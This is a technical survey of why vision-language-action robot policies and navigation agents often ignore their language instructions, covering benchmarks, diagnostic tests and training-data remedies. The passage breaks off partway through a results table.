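# Training Agents to Use Their Instructions: Remedies for Language-Ignoring Shortcuts

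## How an agent can succeed without using its instruction

A language-conditioned agent chooses actions using a learned rule, called a policy. The policy takes two inputs, the agent's current observation and an instruction in ordinary language. In the same kitchen, for example, a robot should open the drawer on one request and lift the cup on another. But such agents can score well in tests even when the instruction has little influence on their actions. An agent takes a scene shortcut when it does whatever task went with that scene in training, regardless of the instruction. It takes an instruction shortcut when the instruction makes it go to a memorized place or repeat a memorized movement, even if the scene has changed. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a robot policy in which the word "red" triggered a learned downward motion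 even when the red object was in the upper position. Both shortcuts are failures of grounding, which means using the instruction and the current scene together to choose the action, so that a change in either changes the action when it should.

Most of these agents learn by imitation. A person demonstrates each task, usually by steering the robot remotely, and the recording keeps the observation and the action at every moment along with the instruction for the episode. Behavioral cloning, the plainest form of imitation learning, then adjusts the policy until it reproduces the recorded actions. Write o for the observations so far, ℓ for the instruction, a for the demonstrator's action and π for the policy. The objective that Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, use for robot arms is, slightly simplified, to choose the π that minimizes the average over demonstrations of

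Σₜ L(π(o≤ₜ, ℓ), aₜ)

where L penalizes the difference between the predicted and the recorded action. This objective rewards matching the actions and nothing else. A policy that can predict them from the images alone pays no penalty for leaving the instruction unused.

In vision-and-language navigation (VLN), an agent uses its camera to follow a written route description through a building. One description begins "Head upstairs and walk past the piano through an archway directly in front" and ends by telling the agent to wait beside moose antlers on a wall. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy built by taking a vision-language model pretrained on large collections of images and text and training it further to output actions. A typical instruction is "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket." Early VLAs generate actions one token at a time, as a language model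 generates words. Many newer ones add a separate network that generates continuous arm movements.

### Navigation, where the doubt began

*Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced Room-to-Room (R2R), the standard VLN test bed, which is built from panoramic photographs of 90 real buildings. It has 7,189 routes, about 10 meters long on average. Crowd workers wrote three instructions for each route, giving 21,567 instructions that average 29 words. The agent moves from one photographed viewpoint to the next and decides when to stop. An episode succeeds if the agent stops within 3 meters of the goal. In buildings absent from training, people succeeded 86.4% of the time and the first trained network 20.4%. An agent that turned in a random direction and walked forward five times succeeded 13.2% of the time.

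Success rate takes no account of detours. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, therefore proposed success weighted by path length, or SPL:

SPL = (1/N) Σᵢ Sᵢ · dᵢ / max(pᵢ, dᵢ)

N is the number of episodes, Sᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, dᵢ is the shortest distance from start to goal, and pᵢ is the distance the agent actually traveled. An agent scores 0.5 if it reaches the goal by the shortest path in half its episodes and fails in the rest, or if it always succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary. Both measures remain standard. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) gives 3 meters as the usual threshold and treats SPL as a key metric.

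Neither measure checks whether the agent took the route that the instruction described. For that purpose Ilharco, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*, introduced nDTW. Dynamic time warping (DTW) pairs the points of the agent's path Q with the points of the reference path R, keeping both in order, and finds the pairing with the smallest total distance. The normalized score is

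nDTW = exp(−DTW(R, Q) / (|R| · d))

where |R| is the number of points on the reference path and d is the success threshold. A perfect match scores 1. If the total distance comes to 3 meters per reference point, with a 3-meter threshold, the score is e⁻¹, or about 0.37.

In one experiment on a variant of R2R with winding routes, one agent was rewarded for getting closer to the goal and another for keeping to the described path. Their success rates were nearly the same, at 28.7% and 28.5%, but nDTW, which measures how closely an agent follows the described path, was 26.9% for the first and 30.4% for the second. The survey *Vision-Language Navigation* (2021) observed that it was unclear what part language understanding played in rising R2R scores, because the mainstream metrics measured whether agents completed the goal.

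In the same year, *Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2021) tested nine trained agents by hiding selected words in the test instructions and comparing the drop in performance with the drop from hiding the same number of random words. For PREVALENT, an R2R agent with a success rate of 57%, hiding every noun reduced success by a fifth in relative terms, against 8% for random words. Hiding direction words such as "left" and "stop" reduced it by 11%, against 3%. Indoor agents were therefore using both object and direction words. Outdoor agents, which navigate city streets, depended heavily on direction words, and hiding nouns hurt their performance less than hiding random words did.

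When Zhu and colleagues masked the objects in the images that the instruction mentioned, R2R agents still succeeded more than 44% of the time, only slightly less often than when random objects were masked. An agent that matched the word "table" to the table in view should have done worse. The agents ground language unevenly, but they are far from ignoring it entirely. Still, PREVALENT succeeded roughly 46% of the time with no nouns in its instructions, which suggests that an agent can recover much of a route from the building and the remaining words.

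### Test beds for robot arms

For manipulation the most widely used benchmark is LIBERO, a simulated robot arm with 50 human demonstrations per task. Liu and colleagues built it to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next, and four of its suites, with ten tasks each, recur in the work on VLAs:

- **Spatial:** every task is to put a bowl on a plate, but two identical bowls are present and the instruction picks one out by its location.
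- **Object:** every task is to pick up and place an object, a different one each time.
- **Goal:** the objects and their arrangement stay fixed across all ten tasks, and only the goal changes.
- **Long:** the tasks take many steps and involve varied objects and layouts.

LIBERO's usual test nearly repeats its training. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *LIBERO-PRO* that each test task keeps the instruction, objects, background and success condition of a training task and shifts only the starting positions, by amounts that are hard to see. They added several kinds of change, two of which matter most for grounding. The position-swap test moves the requested object but keeps the instruction, while the task-change test requests something else in the same scene, although some of the redesigned tasks also add new objects. Policies that scored above 90% on the ordinary test mostly failed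 on both. On the Goal suite under position changes, the VLAs OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded, while the newer π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time. Newer tests still build on LIBERO, including *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), which measures how far each policy falls from its own undisturbed score.

*CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021) places more emphasis on sequences of tasks. It simulates a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a button, a light switch and three colored blocks, in four versions that differ in texture and layout, and defines 34 tasks. The training data came from about 24 hours of free play by people who did not know the later tasks, and only 1% of it has instructions attached. In the usual evaluation, as *Diffusion Trajectory-guided Policy for Long-horizon Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes it, the agent receives 1,000 chains of five instructions, and its "average length" is the mean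 number of tasks it completes per chain, from 0 to 5. In the hardest setting, the agent trains on three versions of the desk and is tested on the fourth. Because one desk supports dozens of tasks, the agent can seldom tell from the scene alone which one comes next, although the desk's state rules some out. For example, the agent cannot close a drawer that is already shut.

### When the scene predicts the instruction

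People usually collect robot data by repeating one task in one setting. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, argue that this habit is the root of the scene shortcut. If every recording that shows a cabinet carries the instruction "open the cabinet", the picture already gives the instruction away. They make the point with Bayes' rule, where v is the visual scene:

π(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v) · p(ℓ | a, v) / p(ℓ | v)

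The first factor, p(a | v), is how common each action is in this scene. The fraction corrects it by measuring how much more probable the instruction becomes once the action is known. When the scene determines the instruction, the numerator and denominator are both 1, so the fraction has no effect and the best policy on the training data uses only the scene.

Information theory puts a number on how much is at stake. Entropy, H, measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Conditional mutual information, I(instruction; action | scene), measures how much the instruction tells about the action once one knows the scene. It is symmetric, so it also measures how much the action tells about the instruction:

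I(instruction; action | scene) = H(instruction | scene) − H(instruction | action, scene) ≤ H(instruction | scene)

The inequality holds because the entropy of a choice among instructions cannot be negative, so an action cannot remove more uncertainty about the instruction than remains once the scene is known.

If ten tasks are each recorded in a different scene, the scene determines the instruction, so H(instruction | scene) is 0 bits. If the same ten tasks are recorded equally often in a single scene, each instruction has probability 1/10 and the entropy is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. The entropy is lower when some tasks have more demonstrations than others. If one task accounts for 90% of the demonstrations and the other nine share the rest equally, the entropy is about 0.79 bits.

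The mutual information between action and instruction, given the scene, equals H(action | scene) − H(action | scene, instruction). With a loss based on log-probability, the first term is the lowest average loss a policy can reach if it sees only the scene, and the second is the lowest it can reach if it also uses the instruction. The bound on the mutual information therefore also limits how much using the instruction can lower the loss, though the actual improvement may be much smaller. For example, "put the bowl in the drawer" and "put the bowl on the stove" both start with a reach for the bowl, so the instruction doesn't help predict the action during the reach.

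The inequality limits only the incentive that the data give a model to use its instruction. With zero bits, a policy that uses the instruction and a policy that ignores it fit the data equally well. Which one emerges depends on the network, its pretraining and the course of optimization, and a model that begins with a good command of language might keep some of it. Lian and colleagues therefore go further than the inequality supports when they conclude that a value of zero prevents a model from learning any dependence on the instruction beyond what the scene supplies.

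A high value does not guarantee grounding either. A policy can reach the full 3.32 bits by treating the ten instructions as ten labels, each of which selects a memorized movement. An experiment by Liu and colleagues supports this concern. They replaced each instruction in LIBERO's Long suite with a bare label such as "Task 5" and trained the same network. Average success while learning each new task was 0.50 with the labels and 0.48 with the real sentences. The difference was not statistically significant, so the labels let the network tell the tasks apart as well as the sentences did.

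### Training robots with the instruction removed

Lian and colleagues directly tested how far an agent can get without any instruction. Using a VLA built on Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model with about four billion parameters, they compared the ordinary version with one that received only images as input during training.

Their first comparison used RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, with 24 tabletop tasks for a humanoid robot and 50 trials per task. The vision-only policy succeeded in 44.6% of trials and the ordinary policy in 47.8%. With 1,200 trials per policy, that 3.2-point gap is only about one and a half standard errors. The results varied by task, however. The vision-only policy did slightly better on the six tasks that involve putting something into a cabinet, drawer or microwave and closing it (54.0% against 50.3%), but clearly worse on the four that start with an object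 on a plate (42.0% against 58.5%).

The LIBERO results separate the cases more sharply. Lian and colleagues trained on all four suites together and ran 500 trials on each:

| LIBERO suite | Trained with instructions | Trained on images only |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three suites each scene goes with a single task, so a policy can identify the task by recognizing the scene. In Goal the ten tasks share one scene, and the vision-only policy's 9.8% is about what an agent would score by carrying out one of them at random. These results match the worked example from the previous section, where the instruction is almost unnecessary near 0 bits, but an agent without it can only guess the task near 3.32 bits. Seen alone, the vision-only policy's four-suite average of 71.4% could be mistaken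 for the score of a mediocre instruction follower.

A high score without instructions in the table shows that the benchmark does not require them, but not whether a policy trained with instructions uses them. The ordinary policy's 97.4% on Goal shows that it uses them at least where the task requires them. Evidence about trained policies has to come from changing their input. Zhou and colleagues replaced the salad-dressing instruction with strings such as "fdsgfdsgsd", and the arm still went to the dressing, picked it up and moved to place it, along nearly the same path as before. They present this as an example and do not report how often the failure occurs.

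In the last of the three experiments, Lian and colleagues trained policies on BridgeDataV2 and Fractal, two large and varied collections of real-robot recordings. They tested in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose results correlate strongly with real-robot performance, according to *Chain of World* (2026). The training loss was 0.13 for the vision-only policy and 0.08 for the ordinary one. Lian and colleagues call these losses comparable, although the first is more than 60% higher. Still, the vision-only policy had learned a good deal about predicting the actions from images alone. In SimplerEnv it almost never succeeded, while the ordinary policy succeeded 55.2% of the time.

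This collapse may have occurred because the policy had fitted the recordings through incidental cues that were missing from the simulator, such as the lighting or background features that Lian and colleagues suspect. Ambiguity of the kind found in LIBERO Goal probably does not explain it, because each of the four SimplerEnv tasks has its own objects, such as a spoon and a towel in one and a carrot and a plate in another, so the scene still helps identify the task.

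## Finding which shortcut the agent uses before choosing a remedy

The two shortcuts call for different training data, so the tester first needs to find out which one the agent has learned. The tester trains the agent as usual, then tests it on combinations of scene and instruction that did not occur in training, chosen so that the scene and the instruction point to different actions. The tester records where the agent goes as well as whether it succeeds. Training a policy without instructions, as Lian and colleagues did, does not show which shortcut an ordinary policy has learned.

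### Crossing scenes and instructions

Suppose that in training, the soup was always on the left when the robot had to fetch soup, and the butter was always on the right when it had to fetch butter. The tester sets up the soup scene, puts the butter in a third place and asks for the butter. An agent with a scene shortcut goes left, to the soup. An agent with an instruction shortcut goes right, where the butter was in training, and a grounded agent goes to the butter. This is a task-change test with the extra condition that the three destinations must be separate.

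A position-swap test cannot distinguish the two shortcuts. If the tester moves the soup from its usual place on the left and asks for it, an agent that still goes left has relied on a memorized place. But the agent could have recalled that place from either the scene or the instruction, since the robot usually goes left with both.

Success rates don't show which object the robot reached for. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore records which object is nearest when the gripper first closes. Its reach rate is the share of episodes in which that object is the requested one. In its position-swap tests on LIBERO's Spatial suite, π0 reached the requested bowl in 90% of episodes but completed the task in only 8.4%, so most of its failures came after it had chosen the right bowl. Among other benchmarks, *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports how often the gripper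 touches the requested object, whether or not the robot finishes the task, and *RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) scores the choice of target separately from the movement.

A test that moves an object has to move it far enough to reveal a shortcut. When Zhang and colleagues moved objects in LIBERO Goal by less than 20 cm, π0-FAST, a version of π0 that generates its actions as tokens, still reached 80% of them. When the objects moved more than 30 cm, it reached 3%. They suggest that an arm heading for a familiar place can use its cameras to correct for a target nearby, so a small displacement can make a shortcut look like grounding. The test should also require only movements that the agent practiced in training, because otherwise the agent may fail because a movement is unfamiliar.

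Replacing the instruction with an unrelated sentence is less informative. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that this cut π0.5's success rate from 98.2% to 64.9% on LIBERO Object and from 98.0% to 11.7% on Goal. The instruction clearly affected the policy, but the drops don't show whether it had led the policy to an object or to a memorized place, because an unrelated sentence has no correct action in the scene.

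### Six policies and two shortcuts

Zhang and colleagues ran both tests on six VLAs, using five LIBERO Object tasks. In the position-swap test, five of the six first closed the gripper at the requested object's old position in 796 of 800 episodes and never reached the object. The sixth, π0.5, went to the old position in 121 of 200 episodes and reached the moved object in 42.

The task-change test split the six into two groups. Zhang and colleagues had chosen the scenes and requests so that the three possible destinations were distinct. The table counts the episodes by where the gripper first closed:

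| Policy | Episodes | Place of the scene's original task | Requested object's old place | Requested object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and, mostly, SmolVLA still performed the task associated with the scene. The three π policies responded to the new request by going to where the named object had been in training. Only π0.5 reached the requested object, in 2 of 200 episodes, so all six policies would have looked alike on success rate alone.

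The split may come from training data as much as from design. The versions of OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA in this test were trained on the Object suite, where the scene always reveals the task. The π policies were trained on all four suites, including Goal, where the instruction is necessary. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) labeled 381 runs of π0.5 by the behavior each resembled and found that a single policy's behavior also varied by suite. Given altered instructions, π0.5 usually kept to the scene's original task on the Long suite but often carried out a different demonstrated task on Goal. A diagnosis therefore applies to a trained policy and the tasks in the test, not to every policy with the same architecture.

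Jiang and colleagues report a result for π0.5 that is hard to reconcile with the table. When they asked for another visible object in LIBERO Object scenes, the policy went for the original target in 86.5% of trials and for the requested object in 13.0%. GR00T N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA, went for the original target in 96.5%. On real robots, π0.5 went for the original target in 80.8% of trials and GR00T N1.7 in 94.2%. Both policies appear to be using scene shortcuts.

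But Jiang and colleagues recorded only whether the arm went to the original or the requested object. The targets in LIBERO Object share only two starting positions, so the scene's original target often stands in the requested object's old position, and both shortcuts then lead to the same object. This overlap probably explains only part of the disagreement. Only 0.5% of trials fell outside both categories, and more would have if π0.5 had often gone to an old position that held a third object.

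### Blocking the instruction's two routes to the action

π0.5 was the only policy that sometimes reached the moved object, which raises the question of what happens in the other episodes. It might fail to find the object in the image, or it might find it and go to the old place anyway. These possibilities matter for the remedy, because in the second case the policy already has some grounding to build on.

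Zhang and colleagues investigated by blocking attention, the mechanism by which a transformer passes information between tokens. π0.5 has tokens for the camera images, the instruction and the actions it is about to produce. The instruction can influence the actions by two routes. On the image route, image tokens take in information from the instruction, and the action tokens then take it from the image tokens. On the direct route, the action tokens attend to the instruction tokens. Zhang and colleagues blocked one route at a time by setting the relevant attention weights to zero in every layer, without changing the image or the instruction.

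They ran 200 position-swap episodes under each condition:

| Route blocked | Reached the moved object | Went to its old place | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Image route | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct route | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

Zhang and colleagues excluded two of the five tasks from the count of reaches because the swap in those tasks put the requested object at the other starting place, where a robot might go out of habit. As a result, the unmodified policy scores 29 here rather than 42, and completed tasks can outnumber reaches.

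Blocking the image route eliminated reaches toward the named object, so π0.5 does use the image to find it. Blocking the direct route more than doubled those reaches and nearly halved the visits to the old place. The same instruction was therefore steering the arm toward the object through the image route and toward the old place through the direct route, and the arm usually went to the old place. A repeat with 250 episodes per condition showed the same pattern, with 35 reaches when neither route was blocked, 0 when the image route was blocked, and 71 when the direct route was blocked.

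In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the two routes different instructions. The image tokens received the request for orange juice, and the action tokens a request for a second object. In 16 of 50 episodes, the gripper first closed at the second object's old place. It never did so when the action tokens received the orange juice request or no instruction. This supports the view that the direct route carries memorized places.

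In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked and completed the task in 196, the same number as without the block. With the image route blocked, it still reached the object in 213 of 250. When every object is where it was in training, finding the object and recalling its place lead to the same movement, so the agent can usually reach it by either route alone. Training on ordinary demonstrations therefore does little to favor the image route.

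The two routes partly overlap, since the instruction tokens already contain image information when the action tokens attend to them. The policy still went to the old place in 61 episodes with the direct route blocked. The experiment also covers only π0.5 and π0, in simulation.

By contrast, blocking the direct route made almost no difference to π0, which went to the old place in 198 of 200 episodes with the block and 197 without it. Zhang and colleagues also measured how strongly the words naming an object attend to the part of the image that shows it. After the object moved, this attention was 6.4 times the image average in π0.5 but 0.8 times in π0. So two policies that fail in the same way can differ in whether they still have grounding that a remedy could use. Zhang and colleagues turned the masks into a correction applied while π0.5 runs, called Pathway-Separated Guidance, which needs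 no retraining but relies on grounding that the policy already has.

### When a word triggers a movement

An instruction shortcut can also attach to a single word. The policy for which "red" meant "move down" is GR00T-N1.6, an earlier version of NVIDIA's VLA, and the finding comes from BeTTER, the benchmark introduced in *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models*. In one of its tasks the robot must grasp one of two objects, a red one and a blue one, with one positioned above the other. Some instructions identify the target by position and others by color. Training had paired "red" with a downward movement, and the test put the red object on top. Every object and location had appeared in training, so the robot had already practiced the necessary movements. The table gives the share of trials in which each policy grasped the correct object:

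| Policy | "top" | "bottom" | "red" (now on top) | "blue" (now below) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |

Averaging the success rates for the two requests in each pair helps identify the shortcut. An agent that ignores the instruction and always grasps the same object averages 50%, because that object is right for one request and wrong for the other. GR00T-N1.6 averaged 5% on color. If it grasped an object each time, it must have used the color words but usually chosen the wrong object. Fine-tuning had changed only its action network and the layers connecting that network to the rest of the model, so the link between "red" and the downward movement presumably formed there.

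Being-H0.5, another VLA, tended to grasp the upper object whatever the request, which is closer to a scene shortcut, although its averages of 65% and 70% suggest that the instruction had some effect. π0.5's scores are harder to interpret because the model often stalled before grasping anything. BeTTER suggests that it stalled because the downward movement learned for "red" and the sight of the red object above canceled each other out.

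### Matching the remedy to the shortcut

The direct remedy for a scene shortcut is to record several instructions in the same scene, each requiring a different action, so that the agent cannot infer the correct action from the scene alone.

Training on scenes that make language necessary does little against an instruction shortcut. Guo and colleagues built RoboFollow so that a single training scene could support as many as 16 tasks. π0.5 chose the right target only 12.3% of the time on average when the instruction was left empty, against 55.7% with it, so the scenes did make language necessary. They then swapped the objects' positions and kept the instructions the same. On tasks that identify an object by its spatial relation to others, such as "to the left of", the target score of π0.5 fell from 99.1% to 45.5%, and that of π0 from 98.2% to zero. The policies relied on the instruction but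 had not learned to check it against the current layout.

The reason mirrors the earlier bound on how much an instruction can tell about the action. Let the destination be the place the arm has to reach. Then

I(scene; destination | instruction) ≤ H(destination | instruction)

If the soup stood in the same place in every demonstration, the right-hand side is 0 bits, and an agent that hears "soup" gains nothing by looking for it. It rises to 2 bits if the soup stood equally often in four places, because the agent then has to use the scene to choose among them. Chen and colleagues likewise conclude that training data should include the same instruction in scenes that require different actions and that the agent can tell apart.

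Some policies need both kinds of data. SmolVLA and π0.5 each showed a main shortcut and a substantial minority of the other.

| What the agent does when scene and instruction conflict | Likely fault | What to add to training |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on with the scene's original task | Scene shortcut | Several instructions per scene, each requiring a different action |
| Goes to the requested object's old place, or makes the movement that a word recalls | Instruction shortcut | Several visibly different scenes per instruction, each requiring a different action |
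| Does each in a sizable share of episodes | Both shortcuts | Both kinds of variation |
| Reaches the requested object but fails to finish | Poor execution | More practice of the movement |

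## Choosing training scenes that do not give the task away

Debiased scene sampling means choosing training scenes so that neither the scene alone nor the instruction alone predicts the action. Demonstrators record several tasks in each scene and several layouts for each instruction. They also spread camera angles and backgrounds evenly over the tasks, because a camera angle used for only one task identifies that task. *HapTile* (2026), a dataset of robot tasks recorded with touch as well as vision, gives every task two possible target states. The robot starts from identical conditions for both, and only the instruction determines which target state is right.

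### Navigation agents that learned the look of a building

Navigation researchers noticed a related problem early on, when agents did worse in new buildings than in familiar ones. In *Diagnosing the Environment Bias in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Zhang, Tan and Bansal, 2020), a standard R2R agent succeeded 56.1% of the time in its training buildings and 47.5% in new ones. Many earlier agents lost 20 points or more.

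Zhang, Tan and Bansal investigated why the agent succeeded more often in familiar buildings than in new ones. Their results suggest that it had relied on colors and textures particular to its training buildings. When they replaced the usual image features with estimates of how much of each view belonged to each of 42 classes of object or surface, the agent succeeded 52.6% of the time in familiar buildings and 53.3% in new ones. Unfamiliar wording did not explain the original gap, because the agent did better in familiar buildings even when the instructions were equally close to those in training. The map of connected viewpoints did not explain it either, because an agent that received blank images succeeded 38.5% of the time in familiar buildings and 41.0% in new ones.

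A year earlier, Tan, Yu and Bansal (2019), in *Learning to Navigate Unseen Environments*, had tried to create unfamiliar buildings by altering the training ones. Ordinary feature dropout sets random image features to zero separately in each view, so a chair that vanishes from one view may still be visible in the next. Their environmental dropout uses the same mask for every view in a building, which comes closer to removing a kind of object from the whole building. A second network then writes instructions for routes through the altered building, and the agent trains on those routes and instructions. The generated instructions were useful because people had written instructions for only about 7% of the possible routes in the training buildings.

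The resulting agent succeeded 62.1% of the time in familiar buildings and 52.2% in new ones. Speaker-Follower, an earlier agent trained on generated instructions in unaltered buildings, scored 66.4% and 35.5%. Tan and colleagues also added reinforcement learning, so the masks probably account for only part of the difference. A smaller gap between familiar and new buildings shows only that an agent depends less on having seen the building, not that it makes more use of its instruction.

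### When the camera angle identifies the task

Even very large robot datasets can tie a task to its surroundings. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, examined Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes that many groups recorded separately. They found little diversity within each sub-dataset and little overlap between sub-datasets, which they call fragmentation. Only 165 of the 182,158 tasks appeared in more than one sub-dataset. When they asked three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel, all three went to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different sub-dataset.

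Their analysis connects the two faults. Let u stand for what matters to the task, such as the instruction and the object's position, and v for what does not, such as the camera angle. Suppose that two sub-datasets of equal size have no values of u or v in common, and that u and v are independent within each. The normalized mutual information between u and v is then

2I(u; v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 4 / (C + 4)

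where C is the sum of the entropies of u and v within the two sub-datasets. If each sub-dataset has one task and one camera angle, C is 0 and the score is 1, so the angle identifies the task completely. With four equally common tasks and four equally common angles in each, C is 8 and the score falls to 1/3. But I(u; v) is exactly one bit in both cases, because the angle still reveals which sub-dataset a recording came from. More diversity within the sub-datasets makes that bit a smaller part of what the policy has to work out. Removing it takes overlap between them.

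Xing and colleagues also derive an upper bound for sub-datasets that overlap. It falls to zero once every task and every angle occurs in both, however rarely, which is too optimistic. Suppose that in one sub-dataset, 90% of the recordings have soup as the requested item and 90% use the left camera, independently of each other, while both figures are 10% in the other. Every combination occurs, so the bound is zero, but in the pooled data soup is the request in 82% of the left-camera recordings, and the camera angle still provides about 0.32 bits of information about the request. Demonstrators therefore need to balance how often the combinations occur, as well as make sure that each one does.

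Adding variety carelessly can make matters worse. In experiments on LIBERO's Spatial suite, Xing and colleagues gave each of two sub-datasets its own range of camera angles and its own object positions, then tested with camera angles from one and object positions from the other. Widening the ranges or bringing them closer together generally weakened the shortcut. But when they increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10, with a different one for each task, the success rate of MiniVLA, a small VLA, fell to zero in these mixed tests.

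The researchers reproduced the problem on a real robot by fine-tuning π0 on 20 demonstrations of moving a tissue bag, all from the left camera, and 20 of moving a snack bag, all from the right. Both bags were on the table every time. When they swapped the cameras, the policy succeeded in only 20% of trials. Reviewers gave its runs an average shortcut score of 0.6, where 1 meant a run clearly followed the camera cue and 0 meant it did not.

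They then added demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both cameras. The shortcut score fell to 0 and success rose to 75%, although the demonstrations still showed each bag from only one camera. Each camera now appeared with two instructions, so the policy could no longer infer the task from the viewpoint. Generating artificial views of the original recordings, as if filmed from the other camera, also helped, with a shortcut score of 0.15 and 55% success.

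Whether a VLA learns the shortcut depends on the model as well as the training data. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained a wider range of VLAs on two LIBERO tasks, with a different viewpoint for each task. SmolVLA showed no shortcut behavior. When they replaced its vision-language model with PaliGemma, which π0 uses, the resulting model was the most prone to the shortcut of all the SmolVLA variants.

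### Several tasks in the same layout

*LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) tested the most direct remedy for a scene shortcut by adding 59 tasks to existing LIBERO layouts, changing the object, the destination, the description of the object's location or the action. If k tasks share a layout, an agent that ignores its instruction can succeed on at most 1/k of them on average. π0.5 scored 93.8% on the 40 original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones. On the 13 tasks that changed only the destination, it failed all 260 trials.

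They then fine-tuned π0.5 on different mixtures of original and new tasks:

| Training tasks | Tested on | π0.5 before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 new | That task | 3.75% | 90.0% |
| 1 original and 5 new | The 5 new tasks | 0% | 28.0% |
| 40 original and the same 5 new | The 5 new tasks | 0% | 4.0% |
| 16 new | The 16 new tasks | 26.2% | 6.2% |
| 40 original and the same 16 new | The 16 new tasks | 26.2% | 27.5% |

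The 90% score is weak evidence of language use, since a policy trained on one task can memorize it. The 28% comes from only 50 trials, and a policy that ignored its instruction could reach 20% on five tasks in a single layout. On all 59 new tasks, the policies trained with the original tasks scored 22.8% and 20.4%, about the same as before.

Hou and Zhao conclude that the model lacks the capacity to learn so many distinctions. The training budget is another possible explanation. The runs with 6 and 45 tasks had the same number of steps, so adding the original tasks cut practice on the five new ones to roughly a seventh. Most of the original tasks also have their own layout, so training on them again rewards recognizing the scene. The policy trained on 16 new tasks failed at tasks for which it had about 150 demonstrations each, which could be due to trouble learning the movements as much as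 trouble with the instructions.

### Several layouts for the same instruction

Chen and colleagues built Equivariant Counterfactual Training (ECT) on examples in which the instruction stays the same but a change in the scene changes the action. In 69% of the 381 runs they had labeled, π0.5 carried out a behavior from training, most often the scene's original task. It at least approximately followed the altered instruction or scene in 27% of runs and moved without a coherent plan in the other 4%.

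The policy still used its cameras to guide the grasp, but its choice of target came from training. In nine runs, the researchers put a substitute in the requested object's usual place and then moved the substitute 10 cm. The arm followed the substitute to its new position every time.

Their robot study is the simplest example of the remedy. A UR5e arm had to put one of four objects, such as a coffee can, into a box. Each policy learned from 400 demonstrations. One policy had 100 per object, all in a single layout. The others had 25 per object in each of four layouts: the original and its mirror images front to back, left to right, and both. In the original layout, "coffee can" always meant the same reach, but with four layouts the policy had to look for the can.

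| Training | Original layout | New positions | Two cans swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layout | 40/40 | 3/40 | 4/20 |
| Four layouts | 37/40 | 30/40 | 12/14 |
| Four layouts, with paired training | 37/40 | 35/40 | 20/20 |

None of the training layouts used the new positions. For the swap test, the researchers trained separate versions of the four-layout policies without the layout that matched the swapped arrangement. Most of the gain came from spreading the same number of demonstrations over more layouts. The further rise from 30 to 35 successes with paired training is small enough to be due to chance.

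Paired training is the second half of ECT. A pair consists of one instruction ℓ, two scenes s and s′ that look different, and the actions a and a′ that they require. Ordinary training draws demonstrations independently. ECT puts both members of a pair in the same update and adds their usual imitation losses:

L(s, ℓ, a) + L(s′, ℓ, a′)

Training adds no extra objective, and the loss does not force the two actions apart. The policy has to fit both demonstrations with the same parameters, and it cannot do so using only the instruction.

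### Making the second scene by mirroring

In LIBERO, Chen and colleagues produced most of the second scenes without new human demonstrations. They took a recorded demonstration and mirrored the object positions and the gripper's path across the workspace. They then had a controller follow the mirrored path in the new scene, recorded the resulting movements, and kept only the runs that completed the task. The replay is necessary because the robot's base stays in place, so the arm has to reach the mirrored points differently, and mirroring the original commands would not be reliable.

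The first version for the Object suite mirrored the scenes from front to back, which cut ordinary success from 94.2% to 23.8%. The correct movement had changed, but the most visible landmarks remained in similar parts of the image. The policy therefore received two nearly identical images with the same instruction but different correct actions, and had little basis for choosing between them. Ordinary success was 97.4% when the researchers also shifted the mirrored scenes, and 93.2% with left-right mirroring. The scenes in a pair must look different as well as require different actions.

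Visible differences were not enough by themselves. In these trials on the Object suite alone, position-swap success was still only 1.0% with left-right mirroring and 1.6% with front-back mirroring plus a shift. The larger gains came when Chen and colleagues trained on all four suites together. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs:

| Suite | Swap: standard | Swap: ECT data | Swap: data and loss | Task change: standard | Task change: ECT data | Task change: data and loss |
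|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 52.7 | 72.1 | 74.4 | 22.3 | 18.5 | 22.1 |
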